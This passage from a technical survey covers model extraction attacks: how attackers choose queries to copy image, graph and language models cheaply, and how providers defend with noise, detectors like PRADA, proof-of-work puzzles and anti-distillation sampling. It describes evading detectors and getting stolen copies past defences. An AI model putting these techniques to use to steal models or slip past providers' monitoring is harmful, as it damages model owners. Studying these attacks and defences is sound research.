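Selection may be more valuable with generated images than with a pool of photographs, because so many generated images are poor queries. *CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) filters the generator's output and sends the victim only the harder images, balanced across classes. It matched the final accuracy of earlier work with up to 75.7% fewer queries. It also uses several generators and a new way of reusing old examples, so the filter accounts for only part of the saving.

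Pretrained diffusion models, which generate realistic images from text, have changed the figures much more. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker knows the names of the victim's classes. The attacker prompts a diffusion model with "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a truck" and so on, trains a substitute on the images using the requested classes as labels, and then has the victim label some of the images. This gave 81.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries, where earlier data-free attacks did little better than guessing.

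The substitute already had 80.6% accuracy before the attacker sent any queries. Getting 5,000 labels from the victim added about one point, and reaching 87.86% took 200,000. Nearly all of the substitute's accuracy came from the diffusion model and the list of class names, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of prior knowledge than for efficient extraction.

Real images from the task still work much better than generated ones when queries are scarce. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) searched a diffusion model's internal space for useful images and reached 52.1% agreement on house numbers with 2,000 queries. Jagielski and colleagues' attacker reached 79.48% with 250 real photographs and ordinary training.

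### When is a saved label worth the computation?

Shafran and colleagues ask whether extraction saves money. They estimate that human labels for CIFAR-10's 60,000 images would cost \$2,000 from Google's labelling service or \$2,400 from Amazon's, and treat the images as free. Compared with Amazon's price, an attacker who sends 20 million generated queries breaks even at \$0.00012 per label, while one who sends 3,000 in-distribution images breaks even at \$0.80.

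The second figure is too favourable to the attacker, because 3,000 labels give a much weaker model than 60,000. According to the paper's findings, human labels for the same 3,000 images would work just as well, and they would cost \$120 at Amazon's rate of 4 cents each. The attacker should therefore pay the victim no more than 4 cents per label. That is still 400 times what Amazon charged for a prediction in 2016, so a victim can be a very cheap labelling service for someone who already has the right data.

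Whether it pays to select queries is a separate calculation. Selection saves labels but requires more training, and it needs a larger pool than random sampling, which uses only the items it sends. Let $p$ be the price of a label, $s$ the number of labels saved, $E$ the cost of the extra computation, $c$ the cost of collecting one item, $m$ the size of the pool and $n$ the number of queries that random sampling would need. Selection is cheaper if

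$$p\,s>E+c\,(m-n).$$

In an ActiveThief attack with K-centre and 20,000 queries, scoring the pool takes little compute compared with training. The attacker sets aside 4,000 labels for validation, trains on 2,000, and adds 1,400 in each of ten rounds. Retraining from scratch each time means training on sets of 2,000, 3,400 and so on up to 16,000 images, or 99,000 in total. Scoring the pool takes about 917,000 predictions, but training goes over each image many times. If it makes 200 passes, and each pass over an image takes as much compute as three predictions, scoring adds less than 2%.

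Suppose that a rented processor costs \$2 an hour and can train a network on 20,000 small images in that time. Selection then costs about \$10 in computation, while an attacker using random sampling trains once for about \$2. With the savings estimated earlier for K-centre, and a pool that costs nothing to collect, this gives:

| Victim's task | Labels saved | Extra computation | Break-even price per label |
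|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 9,300 | \$7.71 | \$0.0008 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2,000 | \$8.29 | \$0.004 |

At Amazon's 2016 price, the saved labels would be worth \$0.93 and \$0.20, so selection would lose money on both tasks. At 4 cents per label, they would be worth \$372 and \$80, and selection would easily save money. Selection costs considerably more with a committee. Jindal and colleagues' five networks, retrained over ten rounds, process about 27 times as many training images as a single network trained once on the same number of labels.

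The cost of collecting the pool can matter more than the cost of computation. In the traffic-sign example, random sampling needs 29,300 images and K-centre needs 100,000. If each image cost a tenth of a cent to collect, the extra 70,700 would cost about \$71 and raise the break-even price to \$0.0084. With data like medical scans, finding another item may cost more than querying it, so an attacker usually does better to query everything they have.

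The calculation also assumes that more labels make a better copy. This is not always true, and saving labels doesn't help if the extra ones would have made the copy worse. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares attacks on language models at budgets from 100 to 10,000 queries. Two of the attacks trained on the same fixed set of the victim's responses. Their copies were about as capable at the largest budget as at the smallest, but they resembled the victim much less and wrote worse text.

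Query selection is easier to justify when a rate limit matters more than price. At 1,000 calls a day, the rate in the 2018 tweet experiment, saving 9,300 labels would shorten an attack by more than nine days but add about four hours of computation.

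## Does selection carry over to graph models and language models?

Most of the attacks described so far send one picture or one short text and receive one class, but some victims work differently. A graph model classifies an item partly by its links to other items, so its output also depends on items the attacker didn't ask about. A generative language model returns text, so there is no fixed list of classes over which to calculate entropy. Before attackers can select queries for such victims, they have to decide what counts as a query, where the pool comes from and how to measure uncertainty.

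### Graph models

A graph consists of nodes joined by links, such as research papers joined by citations. A graph neural network classifies a node by combining its features (for a paper, its words) with those of the nodes around it. The attacker usually requests the class of one node per query, choosing from a pool of nodes whose features and links they already know.

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *GraphIP-Bench* that the query budget alone doesn't determine what a graph attacker can learn. An attacker who knows the real links can use them to choose nodes, while one who doesn't has to invent both features and links. Some services also take larger inputs. In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025), the attacker sends graphs or parts of graphs and trains on the embeddings that come back.

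*CEGA* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a selection rule for single-node queries. The attacker ranks every remaining node by centrality, uncertainty and diversity, then queries the node with the best weighted average rank. The attacker measures centrality with PageRank, which favours nodes that many well-connected nodes link to. Uncertainty is the entropy of the substitute's prediction. For diversity, the attacker groups the queried nodes into as many clusters as there are classes, and favours nodes near a cluster centre and in clusters with few queries.

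In round $t$ the three weights are

$$\omega_{\text{cen}}=0.2+0.6e^{-0.3t},\qquad \omega_{\text{unc}}=0.8-0.6e^{-0.3t},\qquad \omega_{\text{div}}=0.2\,(1-e^{-t}).$$

CEGA initially gives centrality the largest weight because centrality doesn't depend on the substitute model, which is still inaccurate. Uncertainty overtakes it in the third round, and by the tenth the weights are about 0.23 for centrality, 0.77 for uncertainty and 0.20 for the third criterion. Each attack runs for at least 90 rounds with one query per round, so CEGA mostly selects queries by uncertainty, with smaller adjustments from the other two criteria.

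Wang and colleagues compared it with choosing nodes at random on six graphs, using 20 queries per class and averaging five runs. The last column shows the results without the uncertainty score.

| Graph | Queries | Agreement, random nodes | Agreement, CEGA | CEGA without uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors, computer science | 300 | 91.43% | 93.40% | 91.9% |
| Co-authors, physics | 100 | 93.15% | 95.83% | 90.2% |
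| Amazon computer products | 200 | 88.45% | 90.81% | 87.1% |
| Amazon photo products | 160 | 93.31% | 95.33% | 93.7% |
| Papers (Cora-Full) | 1,400 | 74.06% | 77.90% | 74.9% |
| Papers (DBLP) | 100 | 73.86% | 78.50% | 65.1% |

CEGA beat random nodes by 2.0 to 4.6 points, with an average gain of 2.9. On the physics graph, 100 queries chosen by CEGA came within 1.8 points of the agreement expected from querying the whole pool of about 3,400 nodes, while 100 random nodes fell 4.2 points short. AGE, an older active-learning rule for graph networks, beat random nodes by 2.0 points on average in the same experiments, so not all of the gain is specific to CEGA.

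Without the uncertainty score, the rule did worse than choosing nodes at random on three of the six graphs. Removing the diversity score changed agreement by at most 0.4 points, and raised it on two graphs. The diversity formula may explain this, since four-fifths of its weight rewards closeness to a cluster centre, which means resemblance to nodes the attacker has already queried, and only a fifth rewards clusters with few queries.

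Uncertainty sampling has worked less consistently on images than on graphs, and two differences in the graph experiments should help it. The pool comes from the victim's own graph, so it contains few irrelevant outliers. The attacker also starts with two nodes from every class, which makes the cold start less severe. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker could know enough about the classes to arrange this, but many attackers wouldn't have that advantage.

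CEGA did less well in the benchmark by Zhao, Shen and colleagues. Averaged over seven graphs and five budgets, it reached 83.08% agreement, while MEA0, a simple attack from 2022 that does not adapt its queries to the substitute, reached 83.75%. CEGA did especially badly on the Amazon computer graph, where it trailed MEA0 by 15 points at the smallest budget, 31 at the next and 26 at the largest. A deficit that large on one of seven graphs lowers the overall average by more than three points, so CEGA was probably about three points ahead on average on the other six, which would match its original results quite well.

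Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the graph's dense links, which they think destabilise the centrality score. This doesn't explain why CEGA reached 90.81% on the same graph in its own paper, with little variation between runs. Another possibility is that the victim was badly trained. In the benchmark's tests of defences, a victim of the same design that returned only its top class classified just 34.8% of that graph's nodes correctly, and returning only the top class cannot change accuracy. The benchmark paper shares two authors with the CEGA paper. Its appendix states that CEGA's lead over random nodes held on every graph the two studies share, which is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's main results.

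Selection may not be the attacker's best option against graph models. Two of the benchmark's attacks that generate their own graphs averaged 87.69% and 89.77%, well above CEGA. With photographs, by contrast, attackers who generate queries usually need far more of them than attackers who select real ones.

In *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025), the attacker instead collects real graphs to query a victim that classifies whole graphs. Extraction got worse as the source of those graphs became less like the victim's training data. Using the victim's explanations as well as its answers helped most when the attacker could send few queries.

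### Random words against BERT

Google pretrained BERT, a language model, on a large amount of text by having it guess hidden words. Developers fine-tune it on a few thousand examples or more to make, say, a film review classifier. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied fine-tuned models like this by training their own copy of BERT on the victim's answers.

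They tried both real Wikipedia text and meaningless strings of words from Wikipedia's vocabulary as queries. For tasks that need a pair of texts, they used simple rules to construct the pair. For a victim that finds the answer to a question in a paragraph, they made each question from random words in the paragraph, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark.

| Victim's task | Queries | Estimated cost | Agreement, random words | Agreement, Wikipedia |
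|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 67,349 | \$62 | 92.8% | 94.9% |
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 392,702 | \$388 | 80.4% | 82.2% |
| Finding answers in a paragraph (SQuAD) | 87,599 | \$115 | 78.1 F1 | 86.6 F1 |

F1 measures how much the words in two answers overlap. If the victim answers "New York City" and the copy answers "New York", both of the copy's words are right but one of the victim's three is missing, which gives an F1 of 80. An exact-match score would count the answer as wrong.

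Random-word queries work surprisingly well for copying language models, given that noise images are nearly useless for copying most image classifiers. Pretraining seems to be the main reason, because a pretrained copy already encodes a good deal about language and only has to learn the task from the queries. A smaller network without pretraining scored 79.5 F1 against the true SQuAD answers when trained on real questions labelled by the victim, but 55.9 when trained on random words. BERT scored 79.1 with the same kind of random-word queries.

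Random words, though, failed completely on a fourth task, yes/no questions about a paragraph. They were also inefficient on film reviews, where 6,735 Wikipedia queries gave a more accurate copy (89.6%) than 33,675 random-word queries (89.0%). Using real text therefore saved at least 80% of the queries, without any selection within the pool.

Soft labels mattered little here. Using hard labels instead lowered agreement by 0.7 points on film reviews and 1.3 on sentence pairs, whereas soft labels improved ActiveThief's result on CIFAR-10 by 13 points.

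### Queries on which models agree

Krishna and colleagues also tested a form of selection, and their result conflicts with query by committee. They trained five SQuAD victims that differed only in their random starting points. The five gave similar answers to real questions (90.4 F1 between pairs of models), but much less similar answers to the Wikipedia queries (53.0) and random words (41.2).

They then sorted a large pool of queries by how well the five victims agreed on each one. Copies trained on the queries with the highest agreement consistently beat copies trained on the same number of random queries, and copies trained on the queries with the lowest agreement did worst. The difference was largest when few queries were used.

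This is probably because, when equally good victims disagree about a query, the answer depends on chance differences in training, so the copy learns little about the task from it. Another result in the paper supports this explanation. The copy trained on Wikipedia queries agreed with its victim at 86.6 F1 on real questions, but at only 59.2 on new queries of the kind it had trained on.

An attacker can't use this rule directly, because it needs several victims trained for the same task. Krishna and colleagues suggested measuring agreement between copies instead, but left this for later work. Agreement between copies may not work as well, since copies can also disagree because they were trained on too few labels. Krishna and colleagues had limited success with an active-learning method that altered the words of a query to bring it closer to the decision boundary.

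### Filtering Wikipedia for relevant text

If arbitrary answers are the problem, an attacker can try to avoid irrelevant queries from the start. *MeaeQ* (Dai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) does this with a public model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. For a victim that classifies film reviews, the attacker tests each Wikipedia sentence against "This is a movie review" and keeps those that the model gives at least a 95% probability of implying it.

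The attacker then groups the remaining sentences into as many clusters as there are queries to send, and queries the sentence nearest each centre. The attacker selects every sentence before sending the first query, so MeaeQ avoids the cold start that comes from relying on an early substitute. But the attacker also can't change the selection when the victim's answers are unhelpful.

Dai and colleagues compared it with random and uncertainty sampling from the same text, using hard labels and ten runs per setting. The table shows mean agreement at the smallest and largest of the three main budgets. Random sampling here works in rounds, as uncertainty sampling does.

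| Victim's task | Queries | Random | Uncertainty | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 44.3% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
| Hate speech | 574 | 51.0% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 201 | 73.9% | 74.1% | 82.5% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 536 | 84.0% | 82.8% | 86.5% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 120 | 55.2% | 56.3% | 65.3% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 320 | 59.8% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| News topics (AG News) | 360 | 81.1% | 76.3% | 81.9% |
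| News topics (AG News) | 960 | 80.0% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

These gains from choosing queries are among the largest in the extraction literature, and they come at budgets of a few hundred queries. On hate speech, the likely cause is class imbalance. Dai and colleagues found that random text could produce up to 30 answers of one class for every answer of the other. At that ratio, 191 queries would yield about six examples of the rare class. Uncertainty sampling eventually finds more of them, and by 574 queries it had nearly caught up with MeaeQ.

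The gains on news topics are small, which Dai and colleagues suggest is because much of Wikipedia already resembles news. Chance also affects the results. When they drew all the random queries at once instead of in rounds, agreement at the smallest budget fell from 73.9% to 67.8% on SST-2 and from 81.1% to 75.9% on AG News. Neither method uses the text to choose queries, so differences of five or six points can arise without better selection.

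A closer pool can still beat a better rule. Dai and colleagues also copied the IMDB victim with random queries from other sources:

| Source of the queries | 120 queries | 200 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, random | 53.4% | 59.8% | 63.2% |
| Wikipedia, MeaeQ | 65.3% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Other film reviews (SST-2), random | 70.8% | 72.3% | 76.5% |
| The victim's training texts, random | 75.5% | 80.0% | 84.7% |

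An attacker who had the victim's training texts and used no selection rule did better than MeaeQ at every budget. An attacker with other film reviews did better than MeaeQ at 120 queries but slightly worse at larger budgets. With 200 queries, MeaeQ did better than an attacker who had only Wikipedia and picked 800 queries at random, reaching 66.8%.

The relevance filter accounts for most of this effect. When Dai and colleagues removed it, agreement fell at every budget they tested. The clustering step mattered less as the budget grew, and it has no effect once the attacker can query every sentence that passes the filter.

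### Large language models as labellers

A large language model can also serve as a classifier if the prompt lists the classes. Dai and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to label sentences as hateful or not and trained copies on its answers to about 1,531 queries. Their largest copy reached 85.4% agreement with ChatGPT using queries selected by MeaeQ, compared with 76.6% using uncertainty sampling and 59.8% using random text. These are the best of ten runs, so an attacker would probably get lower agreement from a typical run.

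The prompt contained several sentences, and each sentence counted as a query. A limit on requests would therefore restrict this attacker less than the number of labels suggests.

Companies and public bodies can do the same thing to save money, since running a large model over millions of documents is expensive. *LLM on a Budget* (Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025), written at the US Federal Reserve Board, uses a large model to label a selection of texts and trains a much cheaper classifier on them. It draws texts at random and accepts each with a probability equal to the small model's normalised uncertainty, so a drawn text with an uncertainty of 0.6 has a 60% chance of going to the large model.

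This avoids scoring the whole corpus to find the most uncertain items. It also keeps some easier texts in the mixture, which helps because the most uncertain ones can all come from one noisy region. Luccioli and colleagues report needing up to 80% fewer labels than random sampling, but that is the best result across several datasets and five kinds of small model, so the typical reduction will be smaller.

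### When the answer is free text

For a language model, a query is a prompt and the label is the response. When someone copies a commercial model, according to *SODA* (2026), the training set usually pairs each prompt with a response, and the service reveals no probabilities. The standard method, according to *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), is to fine-tune the student on those responses. A response is less fixed than a class label because the model may answer the same prompt differently the next time.

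Agents are models that carry out tasks in several steps, and even their prompts are not fixed in advance. What a web agent sees, for example, depends on what it has already clicked. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), the student attempts the tasks first, and the teacher then rewrites the student's responses, so the student's behaviour determines the pool of prompts. This has some of the effect of active learning, because the teacher's answers cover situations that the student gets into and a more capable model might avoid.

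Uncertainty is harder to define for text answers. An attacker could add up the student's uncertainty over each word of its answer, but this mixes uncertainty about the content with uncertainty about the wording. A student that gives equal probability to "Paris" and "It is Paris" has an entropy of 0.69 nats over the two answers, the same as one that gives equal probability to "Paris" and "Rome". Comparing several students' answers, as Krishna and colleagues did with F1, has a similar weakness when answers are long and can be phrased in many ways.

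An attacker who selects prompts by the student's errors can usually use only past errors, as Marich's third filter does. Subjects such as programming are an exception, because the attacker can run the student's answer to see whether it fails, and so find difficult prompts without querying the teacher.

Selecting for diversity is easier, since the attacker can apply K-centre to embeddings of the prompts before sending any of them. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses K-centre to vary an attacker's prompts in this way, though its attack aims to extract private documents from a retrieval system rather than copy the model.

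A fair test of any of these rules would also have to compare costs, not just prompt counts. Services usually charge for generative models by the length of the text, and difficult prompts may well produce longer responses. If selected prompts produce responses 50% longer than random prompts do, a rule that needs a third fewer prompts saves no money.

The experiments on classifiers don't show whether selection would pass such a test. Dai and colleagues did not try MeaeQ on translation or summarisation, and much of the recent work on copying generative models is about how to train the student. For example, *SODA* describes a method in which a second model learns to tell the teacher's responses from the student's, and the student is trained to fool it. The closest evidence on choosing queries is still the SQuAD experiment, in which the answers were short phrases and the queries on which the models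 disagreed most were the worst ones to send.

Selection may also save fewer queries with language models than with classifiers. In two of the language-model attacks mentioned earlier, 100 responses produced a copy about as capable as 10,000 did, so a selection rule could save fewer than 100 queries.

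## What can a provider do about selected queries?

A provider can see which queries arrive and which account sends them, but not the attacker's pool of candidate queries, substitute model or selection rule. It decides how to answer, how much detail to give and what to charge, and it can close an account that looks suspicious. These defences have different effects on attackers who select their queries and attackers who send random ones, and the difference sometimes favours the provider.

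### Random errors in the answers

Suppose a two-class victim returns the wrong class with a fixed probability $\rho$, whatever the input. An attacker can send the same input several times and keep the most common answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this rescues any query-synthesis attack as long as $\rho$ is below one half. If the attack needs $q$ queries when every answer is correct, and fails with probability at most $\delta$, then

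$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\,q\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries achieve the same error despite the wrong answers, with a failure probability of at most $2\delta$.

For $\rho=0.4$, $q=900$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 1.8 million queries, or \$176 at Amazon's 2016 rate. Algorithms designed to tolerate noise need far fewer. With 40% of the answers wrong, one of them reached a geometric error of $10^{-4}$ on the digit classifier with 64 features after 36,546 queries, or \$3.65 at the same rate.

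About 900 queries were enough when all answers were correct, but that figure is for a different algorithm, so the 40-fold ratio is not the effect of noise alone. With correct answers, the noise-tolerant algorithm needed about 720 queries to reach a looser error of 0.01, and tightening the error to $10^{-4}$ should at most double that number. The wrong answers therefore increased the number of queries it needed by a factor of roughly 25 to 50.

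This protection would harm customers much more than the attacker. At 40% noise, their answers are only slightly better than a coin toss. At 10%, which some might tolerate, the factor $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ is only about 1.6, compared with 25 at 40%. With more than two classes, even an error rate above one half may not protect the model. If 60% of the answers are wrong but spread evenly over nine other classes, the right class still gets 40% and each wrong one less than 7%.

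Selecting queries is still worthwhile for an attacker when the provider gives wrong answers at a fixed rate. The errors multiply the number of queries needed, but they don't change how slowly that number grows as the attacker demands more precision.

### Errors near the boundary

A provider can do better by making errors where selected queries tend to fall. The linear victim with random weights, described earlier, does this. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed the design in 2014. The provider learns a distribution of accurate models and draws a new one for each query.

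Active learning failed against this victim. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the victim's answers to an active algorithm's queries differed from the original model's about half the time on average. Repeating a query and taking the majority answer doesn't help, because the majority is also wrong about half the time.

In the passive algorithm that succeeded, the attacker draws random inputs evenly from all directions, reverses the sign of every input labelled "no", and then adds up all the inputs. The direction of the total gives the substitute's weights. Each input's component along the victim's true weights adds to the total, while the components in other directions mostly cancel out. An input near the boundary has almost no component along the true weights, so a wrong answer to it does little damage.

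The number of queries this takes is on the order of

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\max(1,d\sigma^2)\log\frac{d}{\delta},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\varepsilon$ the geometric error and $\sigma$ a measure of how much the provider's random weights vary. Halving the error now quadruples the number of queries, whereas an active learner facing an undefended victim needs only a fixed number more. So the defence takes away the benefit of selection and leaves the attacker with an ordinary passive attack.

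That attack may still be good enough. At Amazon's rate, a geometric error of 0.1 cost at most \$1 and an error of 0.001 about \$1,000. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions, an error of 0.1 means the copy disagrees with the victim model on about 3% of them. A thief might accept that, but someone who wants to study the boundary's exact position would not.

Honest customers lose little accuracy on average, according to the defence's designers, but those with borderline cases get inconsistent answers. A bank that submitted the same loan application twice could see it approved once and refused once. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that a provider may have to give up accuracy to prevent extraction, but they still consider input-dependent noise the most promising direction for defences.

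All these results concern linear victim models. If the victim is a neural network, the queries an attacker chooses where the substitute is uncertain will only sometimes be near the victim's decision boundary, so the noise might interfere less with query selection.

### PRADA and the distances between queries

A provider can also leave its answers unchanged and look for accounts that behave like attackers. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a detector that measures the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier query from the same client that the victim put in the same class. To save memory, the detector compares new queries with only a subset of the old ones.

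Distances between ordinary inputs roughly follow a normal distribution. Many synthetic queries are altered copies of earlier ones, so the same few distances recur and create spikes in the distribution. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it removes outliers and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic $W$, which is close to 1 for normally distributed values and lower for others. It raises an alarm if $W$ falls below a threshold set by the provider.

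Selected queries can expose an attacker to a detector such as PRADA. With a threshold of 0.96 on a digit classifier, PRADA raised no false alarms and caught the attack by Papernot and colleagues after 120 queries, 20 of them synthetic. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues sent 5,000 random queries undetected, but PRADA flagged it 560 queries after it began searching for the decision boundary. On traffic signs, PRADA flagged it 20 queries after the same change of strategy.

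On a traffic-sign classifier, PRADA's false alarm rate also depended on how customers used the service. At a threshold of 0.87, PRADA raised no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. At 0.94, it caught all four and raised false alarms in only 0.1% of 50-query blocks from most simulated customers. But it raised many more for a customer who sent successive photographs of each sign as a car drove towards it, which is how a car maker might use such a classifier.

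PRADA does not generalise to attacks that use only natural images, as Dziedzic and colleagues point out.

### Newer detectors and their false alarms

Later detectors also consider what the queries contain. *HODA* (2021) measures how difficult each query is for the victim. The provider saves copies of the model at several stages of training and checks how late the predicted class settled. A query is easy if even the early copies predict the same class as the final model. HODA then compares an account's mix of easy and hard queries with the usual mix. Uncertainty sampling should shift the account's mix towards hard queries, at least when the same inputs are difficult for both the substitute and the victim.

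*FlowGuard* (2026) compared three detectors on a CIFAR-10 classifier against two attacks, MAZE and DisGUIDE, which generate their own images. The table shows the share of attack queries each detector flagged and the share of honest queries it flagged by mistake.

| Detector | MAZE | DisGUIDE | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 84.0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| FlowGuard | 96.5% | 100% | 17% |
| FDINet | 54.5% | 100% | 53% |

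FlowGuard found more of the attack queries than PRADA, but its false-alarm rate of 17% would be hard for a provider to tolerate. If one query in 1,000 came from an attacker, the provider would get about 170 false alarms for every attack query. FDINet did no better than chance against MAZE. The results come from a single run on one victim, and neither attack chooses queries from a pool, so they are little evidence of how well these detectors would work against ActiveThief or its successors.

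For language models, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) embeds each prompt and compares a whole window of incoming traffic with past prompts from honest users, so the provider does not have to decide whether any single prompt is malicious. In October 2026, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* tested this detector and others on several attacks. Two detectors recognised an attack that builds its prompts from templates and follow-up questions, but prompts drawn from a fixed pool were largely indistinguishable from ordinary traffic.

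That benchmark's attackers did not rank the pool by informativeness, so it leaves open whether selection would have made them easier to spot.

### Do selected queries stand out?

The most direct evidence comes from Dziedzic and colleagues, who estimated how much information a victim model's answers revealed when queries were chosen by entropy, margin and other rules, and compared this with random queries. On handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, the information revealed grew at similar rates for selected and random queries, so a provider would struggle to tell an active learner from an ordinary customer. On ImageNet, the selected queries were easy to distinguish by all three measures they tried.

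The number of classes might explain the difference, though Dziedzic and colleagues did not test this. With 1,000 classes, many of them similar, there are more inputs that confuse both models, so a selection rule can pick a more unusual set of queries. With ten classes and an accurate victim, most inputs that confuse an early substitute may be easy for the victim to classify.

Some paying customers also query selectively in normal use. A company may run its own cheap model on most inputs and send only the uncertain ones to a more expensive service. Its queries would look much like uncertainty sampling, even if it never trained on the answers. The Federal Reserve Board's labelling scheme does train on the answers, but only to save money. A detector that flags unusually difficult queries cannot distinguish these customers from a thief by the queries alone.

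Successful query selection also affects detection by leaving the provider with less traffic to examine. If a selection rule saves a third of the queries, the provider has two-thirds as much traffic from which to judge whether a client is attacking.

### Charging for what an answer reveals

A provider can make suspicious accounts do more computation for each query instead of blocking them. Dziedzic and colleagues do this with proof of work, in which the customer's computer must solve a puzzle before it can read the model's answer. The puzzle is to find a suffix for a given string so that a standard scrambling function, called a hash, turns the result into a number that begins with $k$ zero bits. This takes $2^k$ attempts on average, so each extra zero bit doubles the work, but the provider can check a solution by computing one hash.

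To set the difficulty, the provider trains several extra models, each on a separate part of the training data, and has them vote on every query. If nearly all of them agree, the answer reveals little about any particular part of the data, and the provider sets a low difficulty. If they disagree, it sets a high one. This resembles query by committee, except that the provider runs the committee.

The provider adds up these values for each account and compares the total with a typical customer's total after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle rises exponentially with the difference. Because the method uses the absolute difference, a customer whose queries reveal unusually little can also get harder puzzles.

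The table shows the total time to get all the answers, in seconds, for an honest customer with in-distribution data and for a Knockoff attacker who sends random images from an unrelated dataset.

| Victim's task | Queries | Without puzzles | Honest customer, with puzzles | Knockoff attacker, with puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10,000 | 73.6 | 83.9 | 21,283 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 24,000 | 833.3 | 859.4 | 33,413 |
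| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 9,000 | 148.3 | 182.4 | 23,921 |

The puzzles made honest customers wait 3 to 23% longer and the attacker 40 to 290 times longer, but the attacker's delay was still only six to nine hours. At the \$2 an hour assumed earlier for a rented processor, the puzzles would add less than \$20 to the cost of an attack. A provider could set harder puzzles, but honest customers would also have to solve some of them.

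The puzzles add little time to an attack that uses in-distribution data. On CIFAR-10, the MixMatch attack produced a copy with 91.7% accuracy from 8,000 queries, and the puzzles lengthened the attack from 132 to 163 seconds, about the same proportion as for an honest customer. Dziedzic and colleagues also tried choosing MixMatch's queries by active learning, which had a negligible effect on the copy's accuracy.

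They do not report puzzle times for uncertainty sampling. Its queries revealed about as much as random ones on the three small tasks, so the extra puzzle time there would probably be small. On ImageNet it could be much larger. In principle, these puzzles work against query selection, because the most useful queries for training a substitute may also be the ones on which the provider's models disagree.

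Calculating the price also made the provider two to nine times slower to answer a batch of 64 queries. Simpler measures, such as the entropy of the victim's prediction, added almost no time.

### Less detailed and noisier answers

Returning only hard labels is the easiest limit to impose. It makes some attacks much less efficient, as ActiveThief showed, but attackers can still select queries because most selection rules use the substitute's probabilities. Honest customers also lose confidence scores, which they may need to decide when a person should check an answer.

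How much protection a provider gains by withholding soft labels depends on the attack. Juuti and colleagues found that soft labels had almost no effect on agreement in their experiments, although they helped the attacker construct adversarial examples that fooled the victim. A provider could instead distort the soft labels it returns without changing the top class, but *D-ADD* notes that this offers almost no protection against attacks that use only the top class.

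Differential privacy limits what answers reveal more strictly, by bounding how much any one training example can affect a model's output. The parameter $\varepsilon$ (unrelated to the error above) sets the bound, and smaller values give more privacy. Karmakar and Basu tested two versions of it against Marich, using a logistic regression model of handwritten digits as the victim.

In the first version, the provider adds noise while training the victim. This made the copies 2.3 to 7.4% less accurate than copies of an ordinary victim. The drop stayed at around 7% even for $\varepsilon=0.2$, a strict setting. Training with noise usually makes the victim less accurate as well, so part of the drop may come from the attacker faithfully copying a worse model.

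In the second version, the provider adds noise to each output. The results depended on the pool:

- With handwritten letters as queries, copies lost about 10% of their accuracy at $\varepsilon=8$ and $\varepsilon=2$, and much more at $\varepsilon=0.25$.
- With CIFAR-10 photographs, $\varepsilon=8$ had practically no effect, but accuracy fell rapidly at the two stricter settings.

The noise at $\varepsilon=0.25$ is 32 times as large as at $\varepsilon=8$, and honest customers receive it too. If the provider adds noise to the class scores and then returns the top class, the returned class will change most often when the top scores are close, much as in the defence for linear models. That should hurt an attacker who prefers uncertain inputs more than one who samples at random. Karmakar and Basu did not run random sampling against the noisy victims, so we cannot confirm this from their results.

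Differential privacy was designed to protect individual training examples. An attacker can still learn how to do the task from a differentially private model, because a useful model has to give useful answers, and those are what the attacker wants to collect.

### Defences for generated text and images

A provider has more freedom with a generative model, because many different responses to a prompt can be equally good. Antidistillation sampling, a 2025 method, steers a language model towards words that should make a student model trained on the response perform worse. In the October 2026 benchmark, it weakened the attack that used templates and follow-up questions but had little effect on two attacks that used a fixed pool of prompts. A method that rewrites the model's responses gave more consistent but modest protection.

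The benchmark also tested hidden signals that a provider can embed in responses to try to recognise a copy later. The signals did not reliably survive the copy's training. Even when a signal survives, the provider can detect it only after the theft, and only if it finds the copy and can query it.

LADS, the method in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026), targets an attacker who collects responses through many accounts. It leaves the quality of individual responses unchanged. Generative models use random numbers to choose among possible responses, and normally every request gets fresh ones. Under LADS, the provider groups prompts by meaning and counts how many each account has sent in each group. The group and the count together determine the random numbers.

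A provider can set the random numbers used to sample a response according to the prompt's group of similar prompts and how many prompts the account has sent in that group. A customer with one account won't notice, because the count rises with each prompt, so every response uses different random numbers and follows the model's usual distribution. But if 50 accounts each send their first prompt about the same kind of algebra problem, all 50 responses use the same random numbers and will tend to resemble one another. The attacker then pays for 50 examples that are little more useful for training than one.

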